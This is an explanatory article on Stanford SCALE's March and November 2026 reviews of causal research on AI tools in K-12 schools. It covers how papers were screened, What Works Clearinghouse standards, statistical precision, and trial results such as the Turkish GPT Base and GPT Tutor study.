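# Stanford's SCALE review of the causal evidence on AI in K-12 schools

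## What the review found and how to read its claim

In March 2026 a team at Stanford University published *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence in K-12 education (kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18). The team searched 818 academic papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence, meaning evidence solid enough to tell whether an AI tool changed an outcome for students or teachers. Fourteen of the 20 tested student-facing tools, which students use themselves, and none of those studies took place in a US K-12 school. Eight tested educator-facing tools, which teachers, tutors or teaching assistants use, and four of those studies took place in US K-12 settings. Two papers count in both groups.

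Those counts come from the March review, which covers papers collected up to October 2025. On 10 November 2026, the same four authors and Seth Walker released an update. It added papers published from October 2025 to the end of June 2026, which brought the total to 52.

| | March review | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the collection | 818 | 1,686 |
| Papers with strong causal evidence | 20 | 52 |
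| On student-facing tools | 14 | 42 |
| On student-facing tools, in US K-12 settings | 0 | 5 |
| On educator-facing tools | 8 | 12 |
| On educator-facing tools, in US K-12 settings | 4 | 5 |

*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a chapter by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb for an online handbook of education policy research, cites a nationally representative 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND. In that survey, 54% of middle and high school students said they already used AI for school, and 53% of English, maths and science teachers said they used it in their teaching.

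### Who wrote it, and for whom

SCALE, which stands for Systems Change Advancing Learning and Equity, is an initiative of the Stanford Accelerator for Learning. SCALE's faculty director, Susanna Loeb, is one of the review's authors. The review comes from a smaller unit, the AI Hub for Education, which started in January 2025. Chris Agnew, another author, runs the Hub. He told Moon, in *Q&A*, that he spent two decades in outdoor and community-based education and apprenticeships, and was working in educational technology when ChatGPT arrived. Lily Fesler, the first author in March, is a senior researcher at the Hub.

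The Hub keeps the Research Repository, a searchable collection of papers on AI in education, and both reviews draw on it. Government Technology's *Stanford Research Hub to Focus on AI for K-12 Education* reported at the launch that it was meant to let school district leaders look up the evidence before they spend money on a product. Fesler and colleagues list the Hub's intended readers as school district superintendents, state and federal officials, unions, parent groups, academics, education leaders abroad, and the people who run and design products at technology companies.

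The Walton Family Foundation and the Overdeck Family Foundation paid for the March review. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, joined them in funding the November update. Google's LearnLM team also co-wrote two of the 52 papers.

### What makes evidence causal

A school can't tell whether a chatbot raises maths scores just by comparing the grades of pupils who chose to use one with the grades of pupils who didn't, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their grades.

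An invented example shows how misleading this can be. In a group of 100 pupils, 50 are strong and score 80, and 50 struggle and score 60. Using a chatbot doesn't change any pupil's score. Struggling pupils have more reason to seek help, so 40 of them use it, compared with 10 of the strong pupils. The 50 users average 64 and the 50 non-users average 76, so the chatbot appears to lower scores by 12 points. If 40 strong pupils and 10 struggling pupils had used it instead, it would have appeared to raise scores by 12 points.

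The gap between users and non-users combines the tool's effect with any gap that would have existed without it. Researchers call the second part selection bias, and grades alone can't separate the two. Selection bias can come from differences between pupils, but AccuTrain's *Performance Gains May Not Last Once AI Tools Are Removed* mentions experienced teachers and classroom context as other possible sources of an apparent gain. For example, teachers who try new tools early may already be better teachers.

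The same problem appeared on a very large scale in September 2026, in the results of PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Students who used chatbots every day for schoolwork had lower science scores. The OECD warned that this did not prove causation, as El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reported. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, noted that students who used AI once or twice a week scored about the same as non-users, yet the article's web title begins "AI is hurting student test scores". Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) includes a summary of the same data that says scores "fell" where AI wrote the essay. PISA compares different students at one moment, so it cannot show that any student's score fell. AI may well have lowered some scores, but the comparison can't separate that effect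 from weaker students using AI more. The sample of 760,000 students doesn't solve this, because a larger sample shrinks the part of a gap that comes from chance, not the part that comes from selection. With 760,000 students in the invented school, the false gap would still be 12 points.

In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign the tool to students, classes or schools at random instead of letting them choose. In the invented school, this puts about 25 strong and 25 struggling pupils in each group. Both groups average about 70, so the gap disappears, as it should for a chatbot that does nothing. Randomization also evens out things nobody measured, such as motivation or help from parents, but only on average, and the groups in a small trial can easily be lopsided. Trial size therefore matters in the November update, whose new trials range from 20 programming students to 28,833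 undergraduates in an online economics course. Of the 20 papers in the March review, 90% included an RCT.

Sometimes researchers can't assign a tool at random because a district has already bought it for everyone who wants it. They can then use a quasi-experimental design (QED), which compares users with similar non-users. In the invented school, they would compare struggling users with struggling non-users (60 and 60) and strong users with strong non-users (80 and 80), and again find no effect. This works because users and non-users there differ only in past attainment. But suppose the more determined struggling pupils had been the ones who chose to use the chatbot. A researcher who knew only last year's scores would credit the chatbot with gains that came from the pupils' determination. A QED therefore reduces selection bias only to the extent that researchers have measured the differences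 that cause it.

Some QEDs use a different kind of comparison. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a working paper that compared maths problems students can easily paste into a chatbot with problems they can't. Students' behaviour changed only on the problems that were easy to paste, and the change disappeared when students were supervised. A rival explanation would have to account for both results, which is much harder than explaining one gap in grades.

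### What the results are measured in

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out a group's scores are. They divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the SD. On a test with an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.15 SD is 1.5 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

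Two results from the November update illustrate the size of the effects. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 took part in a trial in which teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 SD, enough to move a middling pupil to about the 60th percentile. In Taiwan, 770 high school students took a five-month programming course, and those whose practice problems came in an order adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 SD higher. Both groups in Taiwan had the same AI tutor, so that figure measures the effect of the ordering, not of AI compared with no AI. Interpreting an effect size therefore always starts with checking the comparison group. The spread of scores matters too, because a gain of 1.5 points is 0.15 SD in a mixed school but 0.3 SD in a selective class whose scores vary half as much. The invented school has an SD of 10,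 so its false gap of 12 points would enter the literature as 1.2 SD, far bigger than either of these real effects.

It also matters whether students had access to the AI when researchers measured the outcome. A student who gets nine problems right with a chatbot open may have learned how to do them or may have copied the answers, and researchers can tell which only by giving an unassisted test, one that students take without AI. Barnard and colleagues distinguish task performance from learning, and they observe that many of the studies measured performance while the tool was still available or shortly afterwards.

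Most papers in the Research Repository are preprints, which are released before other experts have reviewed them. Fesler and colleagues accepted preprints because AI tools change faster than journals publish. To make up for the missing review, at least two researchers on the team read each causal paper behind the key findings.

### Little evidence, no effect, and harm

The only general conclusion the March review supports is that there is little good evidence about AI in US classrooms. This is a claim about the research done so far. People who repeat it tend to turn it into a claim about the tools, such as "AI does not help students" or "AI harms students." Either of those would need many studies with consistent results.

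A well-run trial that finds no difference at all is still strong causal evidence. Accelerate, an American organisation that funds research on tutoring, was still citing the March counts in late September. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes strong causal evidence as "proof that the tool itself caused the change in learning", which wrongly makes it sound as if all 20 papers found that the tool worked. The Hub's own announcement of 11 March, which Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Understanding the Evidence Base on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) quotes, is better worded. It refers to studies that can show "whether an AI tool changed outcomes", which allows for a finding of no effect.

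Accelerate also wrote that none of the 20 studies took place in US K-12 settings. Four did, all of them on educator-facing tools. Educators operate these tools, but researchers can still measure the effects on students. One of the four studies gave AI suggestions to some of 900 tutors and measured how well 1,800 American pupils mastered their maths. The March review found no strong studies of American schoolchildren using AI themselves, and Barnard and colleagues keep that qualifier when they restate the finding.

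Most of the other 798 papers did not test for benefits, so they should not be counted as having failed to find any. Nearly half of the papers in the collection are descriptive, and about as many are technical work, such as building a data set or testing a model's accuracy (a paper can be both). Such work can be good without addressing whether pupils learn more.

The confusion of "little evidence" with "no effect" is clearest in the news coverage of the November update. *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026) opens with the sentence "Most AI tools don't help students learn." Nobody knows whether that is true, because most AI tools on sale to schools have never been through a trial. Among those that have, Walker and colleagues found gains in some studies and none in others, and they write that neither of the two broad kinds of student use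 "consistently improves learning". The article's photo caption correctly says that many student-facing tools lack strong evidence that they improve learning.

To show that a tool has no effect, researchers need enough students who actually use it. SCALE ran into this problem with a trial of an AI reading tutor for 355 elementary pupils, nearly half of whom never opened it. Reading scores did not improve, but Carly Robinson, SCALE's research director and an author of the study, would not conclude that AI tutoring fails. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," she said in SCALE Initiative's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. Schools can still learn something from the trial about what happens when they offer such a tutor, which is arguably what they most need to know. But we still don't know how regular use would affect a child's reading.

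Fesler and colleagues do report evidence of harm. In a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, those who practised maths with a general-purpose chatbot did worse on the unassisted exam than classmates who practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints but withheld answers did about as well as those who practised without AI. In Brazil, AI feedback on practice essays raised students' scores on a high-stakes writing exam. Each result holds for one tool, one group of students and one exam. Fesler and colleagues call the evidence from abroad "suggestive rather than definitive" for US K-12 schools.

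## How 818 papers were reduced to 20

Fesler and colleagues removed most of the 818 papers before judging the quality of any study. They set aside 715 because of their research design or the kind of user they covered, which left 103 trials and quasi-experiments. Checks on relevance and method then removed 83 of those, leaving 20. The second cut is more telling because these studies were designed to measure an effect, and four in five still fell short of the team's standard.

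### The March selection, step by step

The Hub updates the Research Repository every month by searching arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share preprints. It looks for new or revised papers that contain the word "education" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". SCALE's staff and visitors to the website can also suggest papers, but in October 2025 about 710 papers, or 87% of the collection, came from arXiv.

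A large language model then scores the algebra paper from 1 to 10 for its relevance to AI in US K-12 education. A researcher confirms or changes the score, and the paper enters the Repository if its final score is at least 8. Nobody judges its quality at this stage. The Hub aims to include every paper on AI in American schools, and it adds papers on other countries and on settings outside schools that its readers might find useful. As a result, 64% of the collection and seven of the 20 accepted papers concern colleges and universities.

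Next, the model tags the paper by what the AI does, who uses it, the students' ages, the goal and the study design. Only papers tagged as RCTs (about 8% of the collection) or QEDs (5%) can reach the key findings, and 103 of them went forward. Fesler and colleagues compared the model's tags with human coding and found "reasonable agreement", though they give no figure. If the model mistook the algebra trial for a descriptive study, the trial would drop out here and no later step would restore it.

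The 103 papers then went through two automated checks. One checked whether each paper was complete enough to review, studied a population that fit K-12 education, used a tool relevant to K-12, and reported at least one educational outcome. Ninety-three papers (90%) met all four criteria. The population criterion must have been somewhat loose, because seven university studies passed.

The other check assessed each paper's method, using criteria from the 2022 handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), a US Education Department programme that judges education research. The model rated each paper from 1 to 3 on features such as the fairness of the test and the similarity of the groups. A paper failed if it scored 1 on any feature, and 61 of the 103 papers (59%) passed.

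The team began with eight features but used only six, because the model was bad at rating the other two. These were the reliability of the outcome measure and "compositional change", meaning people leaving or joining the groups after the study has assigned them. The model's ratings on these two didn't match the quality of the papers and tended to be too harsh, so Fesler and colleagues ignored them. This was safer because it sent more papers on to human readers, but it also left those readers as the only check for participants dropping out, which can undermine a trial that began well.

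At least 51 papers must have passed both checks, because only ten failed the one on relevance. Researchers read all of them, could add others, and chose the final 20. They rejected at least 31 papers that the language model had let through.

### The November selection

The update used much the same process on a newer batch of papers. Walker and colleagues started with 868 additions to the Repository, of which 201 were RCTs or QEDs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash screened 185 of these and passed 81. The team found the other 16 while preparing the report and sent them straight to human readers, who therefore had 97 papers to judge.

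| | March review | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | 818 | 868 |
| RCTs and QEDs among them | 103 (13%) | 201 (23%) |
| Papers that passed the automated methods check | 61 of 103 (59%) | 81 of 185 (44%) |
| Papers that researchers read | at least 51 | 97 |
| Papers accepted | 20 | 32 |
| Accepted, as a share of RCTs and QEDs | 19% | 16% |
| Accepted, as a share of all papers | 2.4% | 3.7% |

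The share of all papers that made it rose by half, which looks like an improvement in the research. The row above it suggests otherwise. Among studies designed to measure an effect, the pass rate went slightly down. The evidence grew because researchers ran more trials, and there is no sign in these figures that the typical trial got better. (The comparison is rough. Walker and colleagues list all eight features in their automated check and mention no exclusions, so the November check may simply have been stricter.)

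The automated rejection step deserves the most suspicion. In November the model rejected 104 papers, and neither report describes people checking a sample of them. If one in ten of those papers was sound, the update missed about ten, almost a third as many as it accepted. Walker and colleagues list this risk among their limitations. The model was too harsh in March on the two features that were abandoned, so it may be too harsh on others.

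### The standards behind the ratings

Both teams took their criteria from Version 5.0 of the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) handbook, which is still the current edition on the WWC's website. A WWC reviewer assessing the algebra trial would start with the exam given at the end. The exam has to measure what it is meant to measure. For example, a "reading comprehension" test that only measures reading fluency would fail. The exam also has to be reliable, so that the same student would get a similar score on another occasion. One way to show reliability is an internal consistency of at least 0.60, on a scale where 1 means all the questions rank students the same way.

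The exam also mustn't favour one group. If it reused problems that only the chatbot had set, the What Works Clearinghouse would call it "overaligned" with the tool and reject the result. Researchers also have to collect the scores in the same way from both groups. Under the Clearinghouse's protocol for reviewers, quiz and exam scores count only when all students take the same assessment, since teachers may set and mark their own exams differently.

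None of these rules requires students to take the exam without AI. The handbook dates from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and a study can satisfy every rule while measuring what students produce with a chatbot open. Fesler and colleagues note that many of the tools' effects were measured inside the software rather than by outside assessments. Readers therefore have to check each paper for an unassisted test.

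#### Confounding

The WWC defines a confounding factor as something other than the tool that is present for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The most common kind occurs when a group has only one teacher or one school. If one teacher taught all the chatbot classes and another taught the rest, nobody could separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's, so the study fails however many students it had.

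Time can be a confounding factor too. Suppose a district compared this year's ninth-graders, who have a chatbot, with last year's, who didn't. The difference in their scores would also include the effects of everything else that changed between the two years, such as a new exam or head teacher. This rules out the easiest study a school could do, comparing scores before and after it bought the product.

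#### Assignment and non-users

In an RCT, the What Works Clearinghouse checks that chance alone decided who got the tool and that the researchers then kept everyone in their assigned group. The second condition matters a great deal for educational software because so many students don't use it. In the trial of an AI reading tutor described earlier, nearly half the children never opened the program. Comparing only the users with the control group would bring back the selection bias that randomization had removed, because children who log in every week probably differ from those who never do. The WWC treats a trial that drops non-users as "compromised" and judges it as a QED.

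A claim such as "students who used our product for 30 minutes a week gained more" is not an experimental result, even when the data come from an experiment.

#### Loss of participants

Students move away, fall ill or skip the final exam. Losing them does little harm if the losses are small and similar in both groups, but losing different kinds of students from each group skews the comparison. If weak students drop out of the control group while weak students with a chatbot stay, the control group's average rises even though its students learned no more.

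The WWC therefore looks at both the overall loss and the difference in loss between the groups. It used a statistical model to work out which combinations could shift the result by 0.05 SD or more, and it calls those "high attrition". Suppose the algebra trial has 150 students in each group and loses 15 from the chatbot group and 30 from the other. The overall loss is 15% and the difference is 10 percentage points. At that overall loss, the cautious limit for the difference is 5.9 points and the optimistic limit is 10.7, so the trial has high attrition under the cautious limit and low attrition under the optimistic one. Reviewers use the optimistic limit when the tool is unlikely to affect who stays, as with extra materials in normal lessons. They use the cautious limit for things like after-school programmes and elective courses. Under the cautious limit, any trial with an overall loss of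 58% or more has high attrition, whatever the difference between the groups.

When a study assigns whole classes, students who join a class later can also bias the results. A guidance counsellor who knows which class is trying a new maths program may send a struggling new student there. The WWC calls these newcomers "joiners" and wants researchers to leave them out of the analysis in trials that assign classes rather than schools.

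#### Baseline equivalence

Studies that can't rely on randomization have to show that their groups were alike before the tool arrived. This applies to all QEDs, to compromised trials and to many trials with high attrition. The What Works Clearinghouse compares the groups on an earlier test or a similar measure:

- With a gap of up to 0.05 SD, the groups count as equivalent.
- With a gap between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, the researchers must adjust for it statistically.
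- With a gap above 0.25 SD, the study fails, and adjustment can't rescue it.

On a test with an SD of 10 points, the two limits are half a point and two and a half points. The invented school from the previous section would fail by a wide margin, because users and non-users were 1.2 SD apart before anyone used the chatbot. The rule doesn't cover differences that nobody measured, so a QED with no flaws can earn at most the WWC's middle rating, "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations". An RCT with low attrition and no other flaw can meet the standards "Without Reservations".

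#### A borrowed standard

SCALE's team applied the WWC's criteria for method but left out other parts of its procedure, so their selection of the 52 papers doesn't mean the WWC has approved them. The WWC only reviews studies in which most participants are in the United States or one of five other English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). That rule alone would exclude ten of the 20 March papers, including the trials in Turkey and Brazil, and at least ten of the 32 from November. SCALE was right to keep them, because there would have been very little to review without them.

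The WWC also has two certified reviewers independently rate any study that seems likely to pass, and it asks authors for missing details. It rates each result separately because a paper may contain both sound and unsound results. SCALE's tables list each accepted paper as an RCT or a QED and note whether it was peer reviewed, but they don't show which papers received the top rating and which barely passed.

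The WWC's own assessment of these tools would be useful, but it may not come soon. Hess writes in *Can the “Doing What Works Library” Really Tell Us What Works* that the Trump administration has "gutted" the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the WWC.

### Passing says nothing about precision

The standards above protect against bias, meaning an error that pushes the result in one direction, but they do little about chance. The What Works Clearinghouse sets no minimum sample size for eligible studies, and an example it gives for another purpose shows the consequence. In a trial of 80 students with low attrition, the group with the new programme scores 0.40 SD higher. That's a large gain in education, enough to lift an average student to the 66th percentile. But if the programme did nothing, a gap at least that big would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the result isn't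 statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trial could earn the top rating for its method and still leave a school unsure whether the programme works.

How small an effect can a trial detect? With N students split evenly between two groups, chance alone typically moves the difference between the averages by about √(4/N) SD, a quantity known as the standard error. A result counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.8 in all:

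smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(4/N)

| Participants | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 22 | 1.19 SD |
| 100 | 0.56 SD |
| 350 | 0.30 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.18 SD |
| 7,000 | 0.07 SD |
| 7,000 in 20 schools, assigned by school | about 0.5 SD |

The smallest studies accepted in November had 20, 22 and 24 participants. A trial with 22 people can reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 SD or more, far beyond what school programmes usually achieve. Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for earlier scores. If last year's exam explains half of the variation in this year's, the figures in the first five rows shrink by about 30%, but a study of 22 people would still be imprecise.

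The last row needs some explaining. Students in the same school resemble each other, because they share teachers, neighbourhoods and timetables. Suppose that 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools and 85% between students within a school. If chance assigns whole schools to the tool, the calculation for 20 schools of 350 students becomes

2.8 × √[(4/20) × (0.15 + 0.85/350)] ≈ 0.49

The 7,000 students then give about as much precision as 130 students assigned individually. Doubling the number of students in each school would make almost no difference, but doubling the number of schools would lower the figure to 0.35 SD. One of the American trials accepted in November had 6,997 students in 20 schools. With numbers like these, it matters whether a trial randomly assigned students or whole schools, because that can change the precision sevenfold.

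Precision matters most for results of "no effect". Walker and colleagues cite four studies that found no immediate learning benefit from AI over static materials or standard practice software. The four had 50, 97, 105 and 124 participants. By the simple formula, the smallest effects they could reliably detect ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 SD, and three of them split their participants into three groups, which pushes that minimum higher. Even with good data on earlier scores, any of the four could easily have missed a gain as large as the 0.258 SD found in the Sierra Leone trial. They are weak evidence that the tools don't work, and it would be a mistake to treat them as cancelling out the positive trials.

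Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. One accepted trial, with American high school students, had 58 participants. At that size, an estimate has to reach about 0.51 SD to be significant (again without using earlier scores). If the true effect were 0.2 SD, every significant result would overstate it at least two and a half times. This is a bigger problem when significant results are more likely to be published.

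At least 32 of the 52 papers studied fewer than 350 people, and 11 of the 32 new papers studied fewer than 100. The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) describes a programme as having "strong evidence" only if the research covers at least 350 people at more than one site and finds a significant positive effect. SCALE uses "strong causal evidence" to mean that a study was sound enough to learn from, whatever its size or findings. District officials could easily confuse the two phrases, because the WWC's label corresponds to the top tier of evidence in federal education law.

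### What the search can miss

A search that begins with arXiv suits computer science better than education, because education researchers publish in journals, while economists and development organisations tend to publish working papers in their own series. The WWC tells its review teams to search ERIC (the US government's database of education research), other databases, the websites of research firms and public bodies, registries of planned trials, and the reference lists of relevant papers. SCALE does some of this by hand. Its staff and users suggest papers, and for November the team also asked several language models to name causal studies it might have missed.

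The reference lists of the two reviews suggest how much this manual work matters. Fesler and colleagues cite only seven of their 20 accepted papers as arXiv preprints, although arXiv supplied 87% of the collection. Walker and colleagues cite 14 of 32 that way. The rest appear as journal articles, conference papers, company reports or working papers from organizations such as the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some of these may also be on arXiv, so the citations don't prove where the team found them. Still, Walker and colleagues cite only one arXiv preprint among the five studies of student-facing tools in US K-12 settings, which are the studies American schools would most like to see.

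If the citations reflect where the papers came from, about 1% of the arXiv papers in the March collection were good enough, compared with 12% of the others. The 12% is inflated because staff are more likely to suggest a paper they already know to be a good trial. Even so, a proper search of journals and working-paper series would probably turn up more good papers.

Two well-known school trials are missing from both reviews' lists of accepted papers. One is the World Bank's trial of after-school sessions with a chatbot in Nigeria. The other tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp. Neither review lists rejected papers, so outsiders can't tell whether the team overlooked these trials or read and rejected them. If the team overlooked them, the November update couldn't have added them, because it considered only papers published from October 2025 onwards and both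 trials came out earlier. The earliest chance to add them would be the full review that Walker and colleagues plan for spring 2027.

Because of its search terms, the review would also miss any paper that uses "ChatGPT" or "large language models" but never "AI", and older work on software that its makers described in other terms. Fesler and colleagues acknowledge that their search favours recent papers for this reason. They also deliberately excluded the tutoring programs that schools used before large language models, which have their own research literature.

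### Two definitions of AI in one total

The total of 52 combines two sets of papers selected under different rules. The March review accepted any tool that used AI or machine learning, except the older tutoring programs. The update accepted only generative AI, which produces new text or other content in response to what a user enters. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and list examples of the older kind of AI, such as tools that analyse lesson transcripts, score essays or show teachers how a class is doing. They still included the March papers on such tools in the total.

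This makes little difference to the student-facing studies and a large one to the educator-facing ones. Judging by the descriptions in the tables, at least five of the eight educator-facing papers from March concern tools that weren't generative:

- two trials of automated feedback to teachers on how they talk in class
- a Brazilian trial of automated essay feedback from 2021
- a South Korean trial of AI-written progress reports for home tutors, also from 2021
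- a trial from 2018 in which teachers wore smart glasses that showed them which students were stuck

Under the November definition, the number of educator-facing papers would fall from 12 to seven at most, and the number in US K-12 settings would fall from five to two. Those two are the trial of AI suggestions for tutors and a trial of AI-written summaries for teachers. The older studies are still worth reading, since useful feedback helps a teacher whichever kind of model produced it. But the review contains much less evidence on what ChatGPT and its competitors do for American teachers than a reader would expect from the total.

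### Money and independence

Google.org joined the Walton and Overdeck foundations in funding the update, so Google helped pay for a review of a market in which it sells products. The company also has a direct interest in three of the papers. Its LearnLM team co-wrote two of them, which report trials in Sierra Leone and in British schools. The third tested Learn Your Way, another Google product, with 58 American high school students. All three reported results that favoured the tool. A Google model also did the first round of screening in November, though people made the final decisions.

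Nothing in the update reads as if a sponsor had softened it. Walker and colleagues report that tools built for education don't always beat general-purpose chatbots and that handing work over to AI can reduce learning, neither of which helps sell software. Companies are more likely to influence the evidence earlier, when they decide which of their products to test and which results to release, and reviewers can't correct for trials that were never published.

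The researchers' own ties are closer than the company's. Susanna Loeb, an author of both reviews, and Carly Robinson, who reviewed both reports before publication, are also authors of the trial of Tutor CoPilot, in which some of 900 tutors received AI suggestions. Dora Demszky, a Stanford researcher whom the March review quotes on the future of such tools, co-wrote that trial and both trials of automated feedback on classroom talk. So three of the four educator-facing studies in US K-12 settings that the March review accepted have a Stanford author. This may only reflect Stanford's strength in the field, and a randomized trial with 900 tutors would be a strong candidate for any review. But neither report describes a rule that keeps researchers from judging their own or their colleagues' work, though one would have been easy to adopt.

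To guard against individual error, the team has at least two people read every causal paper. One researcher drafts each finding, another verifies it and two more review it. In November the readers worked through a fixed questionnaire, and if they marked a paper as needing further review, two more people read it. The team has published the questionnaire and a running list of the accepted papers.

A list of the rejected studies would be at least as useful. Together, the two reviews rejected 252 RCTs and QEDs. If the list gave a reason for each rejection, other researchers could see which studies had a real flaw and which were rejected because a language model screened too strictly, and they would know what to avoid in future studies.

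## Better work with AI, mixed results without it

Students usually produce better work while they have an AI tool. When they later take an unassisted test, some score higher than students who never had the tool, some score lower, and many score about the same. This is the main finding about students in the March review by Fesler and colleagues, and most of the trials added in November fit it.

It is hardly surprising that students produce better work with AI, since a chatbot can do part of the task itself. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues with 169 American university students, those who got automated feedback on their mathematical proofs scored about 11 points higher than those who judged their own proofs. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, German tenth-graders who got feedback from GPT-3.5 on an essay revised it more than classmates who got no feedback. But schools set work so that pupils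 learn from doing it.

### The trial in Turkey

The clearest case of good practice results hiding poor learning is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In autumn 2023 they ran four 90-minute maths sessions at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum in grades 9 to 11.

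Every session began with a teacher reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards students' grades. Only the practice differed between the three arms of the trial:

- The control classes had their textbooks and notes, and no laptops.
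- The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.
- The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window and the same model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers then assigned whole classes to the study arms. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. Each score in the table is the control group's average plus that arm's estimated effect, out of 100.

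| | Practice | Unassisted exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. The control group's average was low, so this is a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

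The GPT Tutor result is much more precise than the null results from trials of 50 or 100 people, because the data rule out an effect on the exam much larger than a tenth of an SD in either direction. The hints prevented the loss, which is good news. But students who more than doubled their practice scores did no better on the exam than classmates with a textbook, and a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor was a great success.

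#### What the two chatbots had to work with

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both sets of instructions. The researchers told even GPT Base to tutor the student through the problem, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for an answer usually got one.

GPT Tutor was given much more information. For every problem, teachers at the school supplied a correct solution and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to them. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps that lead to it: the first line has a slope of 2/3, parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2). They also included advice on how to respond to a student who thinks the slope is 2.

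The researchers told GPT Tutor to ask what the student had done so far and not to help until the student had shown it. It was to start by giving as little information as possible. A hint could include the next step but not the full solution, even if the student tried to get the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

#### Why the plain chatbot lowered scores

Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT Base's errors taught students bad maths. They put the students' most common request, "What is the answer?", to it ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in the method, and a few were in arithmetic. They then checked whether students did worst on the exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong, as they should have if they had absorbed the wrong methods.

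The researchers think students copied the AI's answers. Arithmetic errors in its solutions lowered practice scores about as much as errors in method did, although high school students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors. The chat logs also suggest copying, since GPT Base users mostly asked for the answer. GPT Tutor users sent more messages per problem, spent 13% more time with the tool and tried problems themselves more often as the term went on.

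Current models rarely get school maths wrong, and the researchers' analysis allows a rough guess at how a reliable chatbot would affect students. For a problem on which GPT Base never erred, they estimate a practice gain of about 36 points and an exam loss of 3.5 points, though the exam estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So a better model would probably make practice scores even more misleading, but we can't tell from the trial whether it would harm learning more or less.

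### Other tests of what students learned

Chen and colleagues ran a semester-long trial with 155 students in an American university's discrete mathematics course. Early access to an AI tool that commented on proofs and answered questions improved homework but had no significant effect on unassisted exams. By the formula given earlier, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could have missed a useful benefit or a loss twice as large as the Turkish one.

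In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) studied students in Germany and the Netherlands who were learning to program in Python, some of them with ChatGPT 3.5. Two laboratory experiments found no overall effect on learning, and a field study suggested worse results. The average may combine two opposite effects. According to Fesler and colleagues, students who used AI covered more topics but understood them less well.

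The measured effect of AI depends heavily on what the students without it were doing. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who had only the chatbot. The trial had no group that just read the passages, so we can't tell whether the chatbot harmed comprehension. Note-taking is an effective way to study, and a chatbot could be less effective than notes but still better than reading alone. Teachers can still conclude that pupils who use a chatbot should also take notes.

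Sometimes students do worse work even while using AI. Stadler and colleagues gave 91 German university students 20 minutes to research a scientific question and write a recommendation. Those using ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those using Google, but made weaker arguments. The result may differ from the maths trials because of the task. Students can copy the answer to a maths problem, but a good recommendation depends on comparing sources, which a chatbot's smooth summary makes easy to skip.

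The best result on later independent work comes from Brazil. Ferman and colleagues followed about 19,000 public school students in 178 schools for a school year. Some schools used a program that gave automated feedback on practice essays, some added human graders to the program, and the rest had neither. The automated feedback raised scores on a high-stakes writing exam. Adding human graders did not raise scores further, although students thought the graders' feedback was better.

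The students in Brazil wrote every practice essay themselves before the software commented on it, so they couldn't use it to avoid writing. That may be why the gains lasted into the exam. But Fesler and colleagues note that teachers with the software also discussed more essays individually with their students. Those conversations may explain some of the gains. If so, a school that bought the software but didn't involve its teachers would see smaller gains.

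*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues, is probably the best-known study in this group. They had 55 university students and staff write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote anything from their own essay, compared with 11% in the other groups. The researchers also reported lower brain activity in people who used ChatGPT.

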